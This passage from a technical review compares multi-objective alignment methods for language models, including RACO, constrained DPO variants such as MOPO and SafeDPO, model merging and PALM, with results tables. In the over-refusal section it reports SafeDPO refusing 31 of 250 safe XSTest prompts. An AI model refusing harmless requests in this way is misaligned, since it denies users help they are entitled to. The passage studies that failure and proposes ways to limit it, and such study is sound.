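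Their own toy problem illustrates the difference. It has two prompts on which the objectives fully conflict, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| CAGrad-Clip, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
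| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad-Clip, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, the clipped version has the lowest weighted loss, but it has raised the first loss more than the plain sum has. Clipping can therefore undo the protection that CAGrad gives to a low-priority objective. After 100 steps, the plain sum has the lowest weighted loss, 0.20, which is the lowest possible at these weights for hard labels that always conflict.

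#### Small batches

Both theorems assume gradients computed on the full dataset, but RACO trains on small batches. Chen and colleagues say a proof for small batches would have to control how sensitive the clipping is to noise, and they do not provide one.

The gap matters because the correction weights depend on the same noisy gradients that they multiply. At a critical point of the full weighted loss, the correction is zero. A small batch still has a non-zero weighted gradient there, which produces a correction that may not average to zero across batches. Training could therefore drift away from the point that the theorem describes.

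Work on MGDA, which has the same problem, offers some remedies. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) describes an approach that increases the batch size at every iteration. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) warns that growing batches may be infeasible in reinforcement learning, where each new example requires the policy to act. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) instead averages the weights over successive steps, which makes them depend less on any one batch. A developer could average RACO's correction weights in the same way with almost no overhead.

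### Experiments on summaries

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a weighted sum of losses and with AMoPO, using full-parameter fine-tuning and batches of 64. For summarisation, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five weights on quality, from 0.2 to 0.8.

The first test paired quality with conciseness. For each objective, it tracked how strongly the policy favoured the preferred summary by averaging $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l))$ over 2,000 held-out pairs. With unequal weights, the other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, whereas RACO improved both on Qwen3. On Llama with a quality weight of 0.8, every method improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO had the outermost Pareto front on both models.

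On a conflicting pair, the quality score and the conciseness score always add up to one, because the two objectives swap the winner and the loser. If 60% of the held-out pairs conflict, as in the whole dataset, the sum of the two average scores is $0.6 + 0.8a$, where $a$ is the average score on the pairs where the objectives agree. A model can therefore raise the sum only by doing better on the pairs where they agree.

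RACO's correction favours this kind of improvement. When objectives share their pairs, an agreeing pair contributes the same vector to both gradients, so any mixture of the gradients includes it. The correction therefore adds to the push from agreeing pairs at every step. The outer front shows that RACO learned more from these pairs in the same number of steps. A weighted sum with a higher learning rate or a longer run might do the same, and the experiment does not rule this out. (The default optimiser in TRL, the open-source library they used, is a form of Adam, which removes most of any constant difference in gradient length.)

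The second test paired quality with faithfulness. Two small public judge models scored newly generated summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts. RACO again had the better fronts, with the clearest lead at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The differences were small on Qwen3, where all the plotted scores lie within about 0.1 of each other on quality and 0.03 on faithfulness, and several times larger on Llama. This test is better evidence than the first because it measures what the models write.

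### Experiments on safety

To test helpfulness and harmlessness, they replaced Llama with Gemma 3 and trained four models of 4 billion parameters each on BeaverTails. Two were already instruction-tuned, and the two base models first received supervised fine-tuning. They scored the answers with separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models from the group that built the dataset. RACO's Pareto fronts were better overall, and on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct it was the only method that consistently improved the balance without sacrificing one objective for the other.

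GPT-5.1 also compared answers directly, with instructions to put harmlessness before helpfulness. The table shows how often it preferred RACO's answer.

| Model | Compared with | Helpfulness weight 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Weighted sum | 63.9% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| | AMoPO | 78.9% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Weighted sum | 57.8% | 64.5% | 53.6% |
| | AMoPO | 43.4% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
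| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | Weighted sum | 47.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| | AMoPO | 45.8% | 47.0% | 63.9% |
| Gemma3-4B-Base | Weighted sum | 57.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| | AMoPO | 66.3% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

RACO's win rate is below 50% in six of the 24 comparisons, all with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 or 0.5. Chen and colleagues explain that in these cases RACO gives up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness, a trade that this judge does not reward. This is consistent with how RACO works, because its correction favours the objective with the smaller weight. For the same reason, some of RACO's wins at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 may come simply from moving towards harmlessness.

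The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which a tie counts as half a win. With so few prompts, a win rate must exceed about 61% to be unlikely to arise by chance. Nine of the 24 results exceed that threshold, but only three of the 12 against the weighted sum do. RACO's average win rate is 56.8% against the weighted sum and 60.1% against AMoPO. Its overall lead is probably real, though modest against the weighted sum, which is the simpler method.

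In one example, Gemma base models trained with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 replied differently to a user who announced a plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan. The model trained on weighted losses advised against it but suggested that the other person might not know how to fix brakes. RACO's model told the user not to do it and said it was illegal.

### Clipping and the radius

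Chen and colleagues tested clipping by training both summary models with and without it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, unclipped CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the less important objective, and clipping improved the held-out scores on both objectives. The benefit was greatest at the extreme weights and smaller at equal weights, where clipping took effect less often.

The best radius varied between models. The experiments used 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for the Gemma one and 0.8 for both base models. On Qwen3 summaries, values from 0.35 to 0.45 gave similar results, though larger values slightly improved quality and made summaries longer. That range is much narrower than the spread between models, so a developer with a new model should expect to search for a radius. This search also gives RACO an advantage in the comparison with a weighted sum, which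 has no radius to tune.

Results on one family of models may not carry over to another. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of combining objectives in reinforcement learning, including MGDA but not CAGrad. They trained small models to answer mathematics questions accurately, concisely and clearly. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to learn with one method, and with the other eight it became more concise and clearer but less accurate. Under the same procedure, Qwen3-1.7B showed this trade-off only with the fixed weighted sum.

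The interference arose even when the gradients did not strongly conflict. Lu and Jiang attribute it to how the rewards vary together. To first order, an objective improves when responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective. An easy objective can dominate the combined score, so that a harder one improves less. Their experiments did not use DPO losses, but they suggest that Qwen3 may be a good model for testing alternatives to a weighted sum.

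### Conflict in particular attention heads

CAGrad and RACO treat the model's parameters as one vector and apply the same correction weights to all of them. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for conflict separately in each of the transformer's attention heads, the components that draw information from selected earlier tokens.

Each head gets a conflict score before any safety training. The score is the product of $(1-\cos)/2$ and $e^{a-b}$. The cosine is between the head's gradients for safety and for general ability, so the first factor is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are opposed. In the second factor, $a$ is the head's rank, from 0 to 1, by how much switching it off changes benchmark accuracy, and $b$ is its rank by how much switching it off changes refusals of harmful requests. A head scores high if its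 gradients conflict and general ability depends on it more than safety does.

Suppose a head has a cosine of −0.2 and ranks of 0.9 for ability and 0.3 for safety. Its score is $0.6 \times e^{0.6} = 1.09$. With a cosine of 0.2 and the ranks swapped, the score would be 0.22.

They then fine-tuned three models for safety on example answers, updating either all heads or a quarter of them. Each cell shows average accuracy on general benchmarks followed by the average safety score, both in per cent.

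| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the low-conflict heads preserved more ability than training the high-conflict ones on every model, by 5 points on Llama and 18 on Qwen. But most of the improvement over training every head came from training fewer heads. On Llama, training a random quarter of the heads recovered 21 points of accuracy, and choosing the low-conflict quarter added only 3.5. On Qwen and Mistral, training a quarter of the heads produced smaller safety gains than training them all.

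Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with PCGrad, but not with CAGrad or RACO. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes another gradient. It greatly reduced the damage from training every head, raising accuracy from 36.8% to 59.7% on Llama and from 49.9% to 74.1% on Qwen. The choice of heads still mattered on Qwen, where the high-conflict heads gave only 55.7% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the low-conflict heads. On Mistral, training all heads with PCGrad preserved the most ability but gave the smallest safety gain.

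A whole-model correction based on one dot product can miss conflicts in individual heads. If two objectives' gradients have a dot product of +0.3 in one head and −0.2 in another, the total is +0.1 and the objectives appear to agree. The correction also does not account for how much the model's abilities depend on each head, and neither factor of the conflict score reliably predicted the damage on its own.

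The evidence is limited because Cai and colleagues trained only the query weights of each attention head and left out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. They also measured conflict only once, before training, and which heads showed high conflict depended on the kind of data used to measure ability. Their objectives were refusals and benchmark accuracy rather than two sets of preference labels.

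A developer could still combine the two ideas by computing RACO's correction separately for each head. If each head's correction is at most $c$ times as long as that head's part of the weighted gradient, the length of the whole correction is at most $c\,\|g_0\|$, so the convergence theorem would still apply. The developer could compare this version with ordinary RACO and with a weighted sum that freezes the high-conflict heads, to test whether the location of the conflict also matters for DPO losses.

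## Making one objective a requirement instead of a weight

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in helpfulness make up for any loss of harmlessness, and correcting conflicting gradients does not change this. A developer may instead decide that a model must reach a minimum level of harmlessness before its helpfulness counts at all. With this constraint, the goal is to find the most helpful model among those that meet the minimum.

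Here are three imaginary models, scored with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and with a harmlessness floor of 0.7:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.810 | no |
| V | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.785 | yes |
| W | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.690 | yes |

The weights select U, which falls below the required minimum, while the constraint selects V. Any helpfulness weight between 0.43 and 0.60 would also have selected V, but the developer could not have known that range before seeing the scores.

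A floor suits a developer who can name an acceptable minimum but can't say how much of one objective to trade for another. It suits other developers less well, because harmlessness above the floor doesn't count. Under the constraint, V would rank above a model scoring 0.79 and 0.95, though many people would think V a poor choice.

### The multiplier as an adjustable weight

With per-objective DPO losses, the floor becomes a ceiling $\varepsilon$ on the harmlessness loss. The standard approach attaches a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the constraint and trains the policy on

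$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{help}}(\theta) + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \varepsilon\big).$$

After each policy update, $\lambda$ rises if the harmlessness loss is above the ceiling and falls if the loss is below it, but never goes below zero. For a fixed $\lambda$, training is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of the losses, with a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the harmlessness loss and $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the other. For example, $\lambda = 1.5$ gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

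Safe RLHF adjusts a multiplier in this way during reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) brought the constraint to DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes that paper's method as dual gradient descent, which is another name for this alternation.

Suppose each step selects whichever of the three models has the highest value of helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times harmlessness, then raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by that model's shortfall below 0.7 or lowers it by any surplus. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 a step while U is selected. At 0.7 the choice switches to V, whose surplus lowers $\lambda$ to 0.65, and U is selected again. The process then repeats a cycle of U once and V twice. Average harmlessness over the cycle is exactly 0.7, although U is below the floor.

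*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) notes that multiplier methods in reinforcement learning often oscillate like this or satisfy their constraints only weakly. A policy that can change gradually may instead settle where harmlessness just meets the floor. If training for helpfulness alone already produces a policy that meets the floor, the multiplier falls to zero.

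When the Pareto front is convex, as it is for DPO losses and an unrestricted policy, some set of fixed weights would give the same model as the constraint. The constraint then only saves the developer from searching for those weights.

### MOPO: floors on preference probabilities

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* proposes MOPO, a constrained method whose name is easily confused with MODPO. It measures each response against alternatives from a comparison model. Let $P_k(y)$ be the average probability that response $y$ beats such an alternative on objective $k$. With objective 1 as the primary one, the problem is

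$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[P_1(y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[P_k(y)\big] \ge b_k \ \text{ for } k \ge 2.$$

The coefficient $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. A floor of $b_k = 0.6$ requires the policy's responses to win at least 60% of their comparisons on objective $k$.

For given multipliers, the solution has the same form as the optimal policy behind DPO, with a weighted sum of win probabilities as the reward:

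$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big[P_1(y) + \textstyle\sum_{k\ge2}\lambda_k P_k(y)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose response A wins 80% of its comparisons on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness, response B wins 40% and 70%, and the reference model gives them equal probability. With $\tau = 0.08$ and no constraint, the policy makes A about 148 times as likely as B. A harmlessness floor of 0.5 limits A to half of the policy's responses and requires a multiplier of 1. Raising the floor to 0.6 limits A to a quarter and requires a multiplier of 1.22.

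MOPO also merges the objectives into one reward once the multipliers are fixed, although the paper objects to doing this. That reward is a weighted Borda count, so its value depends on which alternatives the comparison model produces.

#### The training loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. Estimate each secondary objective's win rate pessimistically, by giving more weight to the examples where the policy does badly. This guards against floors that hold only because of lucky data.
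2. Raise the multiplier of any objective below its floor and lower the others.
3. Use the closed-form solution to compute the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference model's for each response.
4. Train the policy to imitate the responses in the dataset, weighting each by its ratio.

Every 500 steps, an earlier copy of the policy replaces the reference model, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it ends up from the original model.

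The thresholds also reset every 500 steps to 0.9995 times the level that the earlier policy reached. Over 10,000 steps, the 20 resets could lower a threshold by about 1% in total. This schedule keeps a secondary objective from getting much worse, but enforcing a minimum chosen by the developer needs a fixed threshold.

Anyone implementing MOPO from the paper should check two formulas. The printed ratio has no normalising constant, although the ratios should average 1 over the reference model's responses. At the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.08$, a response that wins half its primary comparisons gets a ratio of about 190 even with the multipliers at zero. Without rescaling, almost any floor would appear to be met. The practical version of the pessimistic estimate also has a plus sign in an exponent where the derivation has a minus, which would make the estimate optimistic.

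#### A test with a known front

The paper compares methods on problems where the true Pareto front is known, using prompts $x$ and responses $y$ that are numbers between 0 and 1. In one problem the rewards are $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ and $-\sin x - y^2$. For any prompt, the first is highest at $y = 0.25$ and the second at $y = 0$, so the best trade-offs lie between those values. DPO missed large parts of the front whether it trained on one objective's labels, on pairs where both objectives agreed, or on labels from a weighted reward. MOPO's policies came close to the front, and a weaker KL penalty brought them closer.

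The comparison with the weighted reward is not quite fair, because one set of weights can produce only one trade-off. In this problem, varying the weights would reach every point between 0 and 0.25.

The other problem gives a better reason to use constraints. Its rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$, and any weighted sum of them is highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. Changing the weights therefore can't select a response with $y$ between 0 and 1, but setting a minimum for the second reward can.

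#### Results on language models

The smallest language model in the experiments was phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows average normalised rewards from public reward models, with the primary objective first. The PARM method takes the user's preferences as an input.

| Objectives | MODPO | DPO on agreeing pairs | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
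| Humour, harmlessness | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.36 |
| No hallucination, faithfulness | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.39 |
| Summary preference, faithfulness | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.47, 0.45 |

MOPO beat MODPO on every score. Its leads over PARM were all smaller than one standard deviation across five runs, and PARM did better on faithfulness in both summary tasks. With three objectives, PARM beat MOPO on all three, although a version of MOPO with a logarithmic penalty instead of multipliers beat PARM. MOPO also mostly did better on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with exceptions such as helpfulness on Mistral-7B.

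These rewards do not show whether the floors held. In a separate test with upper and lower limits on response length, the mean length stayed within the limits in every case.

### SafeDPO: ruling out unsafe responses

MOPO's floors apply to averages, so a policy can meet them and still give some harmful answers. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the stricter requirement that the policy give every unsafe response zero probability. It sets the reward of unsafe responses to minus infinity and leaves the helpfulness reward of safe ones unchanged. The optimal policy is then the usual one restricted to safe responses, provided the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. A refusal normally satisfies this condition.

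Infinite rewards would be awkward to train on directly, but they determine how to label every pair. The developer needs a helpfulness preference for each pair and a safe or unsafe label for each response.

| More helpful response | Other response | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe or unsafe | keeps the pair |
| unsafe | safe | swaps the labels, so the safe response wins |
| unsafe | unsafe | drops the pair |

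In the earlier example of a user asking how to become a serial killer, response B was more helpful but more harmful. If the labels mark only B as unsafe, SafeDPO trains the policy to prefer A. When both responses are safe, it trains the policy to prefer the more helpful one.

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss on the relabelled pairs, with one optional change. When the losing response is unsafe, SafeDPO subtracts a constant $\Delta$ from the policy's margin $s$:

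$$-\log\sigma(s - \Delta).$$

The main experiments used $\Delta = 10$. At a policy margin of 1.0, this raises the loss from 0.313 to about 9.0 and the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.27 to almost 1, so the pair continues to affect training strongly long after ordinary DPO would have reduced its weight. *BSO* (2026) criticises the constant as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove only that it leaves the optimum unchanged, since unsafe responses already have zero probability there. It can still affect training in practice, and a value of 50 made the model less helpful.

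#### What it achieved

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF. For the first two columns of results, reward and cost models scored responses to the dataset's test prompts. Helpfulness is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and helpfulness-only DPO scores 10. The last two columns use XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which sound dangerous.

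| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless | Harmless on unsafe XSTest prompts | Refusals on safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 37.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 9.1 | 49.8% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing pairs with an unsafe winner made the model only a little safer than training on all the helpfulness labels. SafeDPO was already much safer with $\Delta = 0$, so most of the safety gain comes from swapping labels. Adding $\Delta$ to ordinary DPO did not make the model as safe.

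Training SafeDPO took about 23 minutes, compared with nearly ten hours for Safe RLHF, including the time to train its reward and cost models. Human raters judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 93.2% and 49.7%. They judged 43% of the starting model's answers safe and 86.8% helpful.

The proof shows that the optimal policy gives no unsafe responses, but after training the cost model still flagged about 3% of responses as unsafe. Dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe also leaves some prompts with no training signal, and these may well be the prompts on which the model most needs training.

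### Choosing the threshold

A minimum preference probability is relative to the model used for comparison. A model can easily win 70% of harmlessness comparisons against a reckless model but may be unable to against a very cautious one, and in both cases the win rate doesn't measure the share of its answers that are safe. A developer who wants an absolute standard needs labels with a fixed meaning, such as SafeDPO's safe and unsafe labels. The hard part is then writing labelling guidelines that separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

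*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* gives a condition under which a threshold guarantees a Pareto optimal policy. To apply it, the developer needs points from the Pareto front, which are not yet available, and the paper describes the condition as overly conservative and computationally demanding. The practical algorithm therefore resets its thresholds using earlier policies. A simpler check is to train with several thresholds around the intended one and measure how much each reduces helpfulness.

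### Thresholds that cannot be met

If the floor in the three-model example were 0.95, no model would meet it. The multiplier would rise at every step, and the process would settle on W, the least helpful model, with harmlessness still at 0.90.

Noisy labels can cause the same problem with DPO losses. The harmlessness labels discussed earlier have a minimum loss of 0.56, so a ceiling of 0.50 would make the multiplier grow until helpfulness had almost no effect on training, unless the policy memorised the training pairs. If the multiplier keeps rising while the harmlessness loss stays flat, the ceiling is probably too low.

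Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, let training relax each example's limit by some amount $u$ and add a penalty proportional to $u^2$ to the objective. A large penalty coefficient enforces the limits almost strictly, while a small one allows larger violations on examples where meeting the limit would most harm the main objective. The developer still has to set this coefficient, which brings back some of the weighting between objectives that the constraint was meant to avoid.

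### Met on average, broken on particular prompts

An average can hide a serious failure. If a model's responses are harmless 99% of the time on 95% of prompts but only 20% of the time on the other 5%, the average is still about 95%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that a Safe RLHF model failed far more often on jailbreak prompts about physical harm than on ones about economic harm.

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that a single safety score can make a model look safe overall while it remains relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. Their method gives each category its own constraint and adaptive margin. This only works for categories that the developer has labelled.

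Hounie and colleagues go further and give every training example its own constraint and multiplier, so that a prompt whose constraint is hard to satisfy gains weight without affecting the rest. In their tests on small language models, this reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance. Their safety task keeps the policy close to a helpful but unsafe model and requires a minimum probability of refusal on each unsafe prompt, without using DPO losses. A new prompt has no multiplier, so its safety still depends on how well the policy generalises.

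### Over-refusal

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, fully or in part, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint, which can make the model cautious when a harmless question, such as how to kill someone in a video game, resembles a dangerous one. A refusal always satisfies a harmlessness requirement, and only the helpfulness labels penalise it. In PKU-SafeRLHF those labels come mostly from safety-related questions, so they may include few harmless questions that deserve a full answer.

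Hounie and colleagues treat unnecessary refusal as a second requirement and set a maximum probability of refusal on each safe prompt. The two limits can conflict when the model can barely distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, and the developer then has to decide which limit to relax.

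## Covering several trade-offs

Each method described so far produces a model with a single trade-off. A developer may need several, because users want different things or because it is hard to choose weights before seeing how the models behave. Training a model for every set of weights quickly becomes expensive, so it makes sense to check first whether the objectives compete.

### Predicting whether objectives will conflict

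If two objectives favour the same responses, one model can serve both. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements could predict this before preference training. The first is the conflict rate of the training pairs. The second is the correlation between the scores on the two objectives when a reward model rates the reference model's answers to a set of prompts.

They paired helpfulness with four other qualities that people scored in HelpSteer and three that GPT-4 scored in UltraFeedback. They trained for both more and less verbosity, which made eight settings. For each setting, they trained 7-billion-parameter models at five or six helpfulness weights using MODPO, with the second objective as the reward margin. A public reward model, ArmoRM, then scored the models' answers to 400 new prompts.

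| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Helpfulness weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: verbosity | −0.16 | 22.6% | 0.9 only |
| HelpSteer: brevity | 0.16 | 77.4% | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | none |
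| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 0.88 | 16.4% | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | none |

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the results well. With a helpfulness weight of 0.1, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Raising the weight to 0.8 slightly lowered both scores, so the weight did not trade one objective for the other. Helpfulness did trade off against brevity, with higher helpfulness weights giving more helpful but longer answers.

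On UltraFeedback, the high correlations and fairly low conflict rates suggested that both objectives would improve, but every model scored below the reference model on the second objective.

#### The re-decoding test

Tsoi and Dönmez found that length and repetition had distorted the UltraFeedback scores. The reference model's answers averaged 234 words. One trained model's answers averaged 972 words, and 97% of them repeated some four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated new answers from the same models, with a penalty for repetition and a ban on repeating any sequence of four tokens.

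| Average change | Helpfulness | Second objective | Length | Answers with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.001 | −0.008 | −49% | −70 points |
| UltraFeedback | +0.137 | +0.125 | −59% | −63 points |

The fairest baseline is the reference model's answers under the same repetition controls. Compared with those answers, honesty, instruction following and helpfulness all improved at every weight, as expected from the measurements, but truthfulness fell from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574.

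The controls also changed the results on HelpSteer, although the average changes were small. Complexity and verbosity now improved together with helpfulness at every weight, even though their correlations were close to zero, and only brevity still showed a trade-off. The conflict rate therefore predicted the controlled results better than the correlation did. Both objectives improved in six of the seven settings with conflict rates below 23%, but not in the one with a rate of 77%.

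These results come from one training run per weight and one reward model. ArmoRM scored both sets of answers, so the higher UltraFeedback scores could mean that the new answers are better or only that ArmoRM gives repetitive answers lower scores. A developer can use the conflict rate as a first check, then train one model at each end of the range of weights. If the two models behave almost identically, there is little reason to train others in between.

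### One training run for each set of weights

When the objectives compete, training a separate model for each chosen set of objective weights optimises each trade-off directly. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) propose PALM in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* to limit the number of training runs. The algorithm looks for a small collection of models that contains a near-optimal one for every possible set of weights.

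PALM first builds a grid of weights. Evenly spaced grids are coarse where one weight is small. With steps of 0.1, for example, the weights (0.95, 0.05) can be matched to (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the importance of the second objective. PALM's grid therefore has finer steps for small weights, down to a minimum size.

The algorithm then trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. A developer can check this because the best attainable weighted reward is a convex function of the weights. Suppose the best score is 0.90 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.75 with equal weights. Halfway between these settings, no model can score more than 0.825. If an existing model scores 0.775 there, it is within about 6% of the best possible score, and the developer can skip training a new model for that setting. A final step removes models that the others make redundant.

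PALM's guaranteed upper limit on the number of models is loose. With two objectives, the limit is about 560 models for a tolerance of 20% plus a small fixed error. In experiments, however, PALM generally came closer to the optimum than evenly spaced or random weights did with the same number of models.

The guarantee applies to weighted rewards. With weighted DPO losses, hard labels and a small beta, covering the trade-offs would require more models near equal weights, where most of the change happens.

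### Merging trained models

Merging needs only one training run per objective. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one model, fine-tune a copy for each reward, and average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k.$$

The developer can choose the weights after training by testing a few mixtures. DPO soups does the same with DPO models.

Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense. Merging can work here because the copies share a starting point and do not move far from it. Over short distances, log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the parameters, so averaging the parameters roughly averages the log-probabilities. If $\pi_k$ is the optimal policy for reward $r_k$, that average is

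$$\sum_k w_k\log\pi_k(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y) + \text{constant}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the log-probability under the optimal policy for the weighted rewards. Merging is therefore meant to produce the same policy as multi-objective RLHF and MODPO. It will not do so if training moves the parameters too far or if the separate models are far from optimal.

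Rame and colleagues state the requirement as an assumption that a merged model scores at least the weighted average of the original models' scores on every reward. They proved that this approximately holds in a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, and it also held in their experiments with LLaMA-7B. On two summarisation tasks, they compared merging with separate reinforcement learning runs by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate runs on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts, so merging two trained models gave nearly the same front as the method that needs more training.

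#### How close merging comes to direct training

Tsoi and Dönmez tested a variant that merges neighbouring MODPO models. They trained six Alpaca-7B models on PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and tried to cover the weights halfway between these. One method averaged the two nearest models, and another used the nearest one. Each cell shows the helpfulness reward (higher is better), followed by the harmfulness cost (lower is better).

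| Target weight | Trained directly | Two nearest merged | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −0.90 / −0.29 | −2.24 / −2.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 1.41 / 4.37 | 0.99 / 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 3.51 / 8.09 | 2.42 / 5.82 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 5.09 / 10.86 | 4.47 / 9.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 6.81 / 12.42 | 5.80 / 11.76 |

Excluding the target of 0.5, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost, or about 22% and 12% of the range the directly trained models covered. The nearest model differed by 1.06 in reward and 2.32 in cost. With only three models to choose from, at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the gaps grew to 2.01 and 2.79.

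Each target lay exactly halfway between two trained weights, and the selection rule broke ties in favour of the lower weight, so it always selected the more cautious neighbour. This probably made its cost gap larger than it would be for typical targets.

Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that neither shortcut reliably reproduces direct training, but direct training is itself an uncertain benchmark here. At target weights of 0.7 and 0.9, the nearest model had both a higher reward and a lower cost than the model trained for that weight. At 0.1, the model trained with a weight of 0.2 also beat the model trained for 0.1 on both measures. Each weight had only one training run, so some of the gaps probably reflect variation between runs rather than errors from merging, and repeated runs would show how much.

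Other comparisons are less favourable to merging. Ren and colleagues found that some mixtures of DPO models collapsed. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that specialist models did poorly on the objective they had not been trained for, which also weakened the mixtures. They also point out that merging parameters for each query takes a lot of computation when users want many different weights.

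### COS-DPO: training one model on many weights

A third approach is to train one model that takes the weights as input. *One Model for All* calls this *controllability*, in contrast to alignment with one fixed preference.

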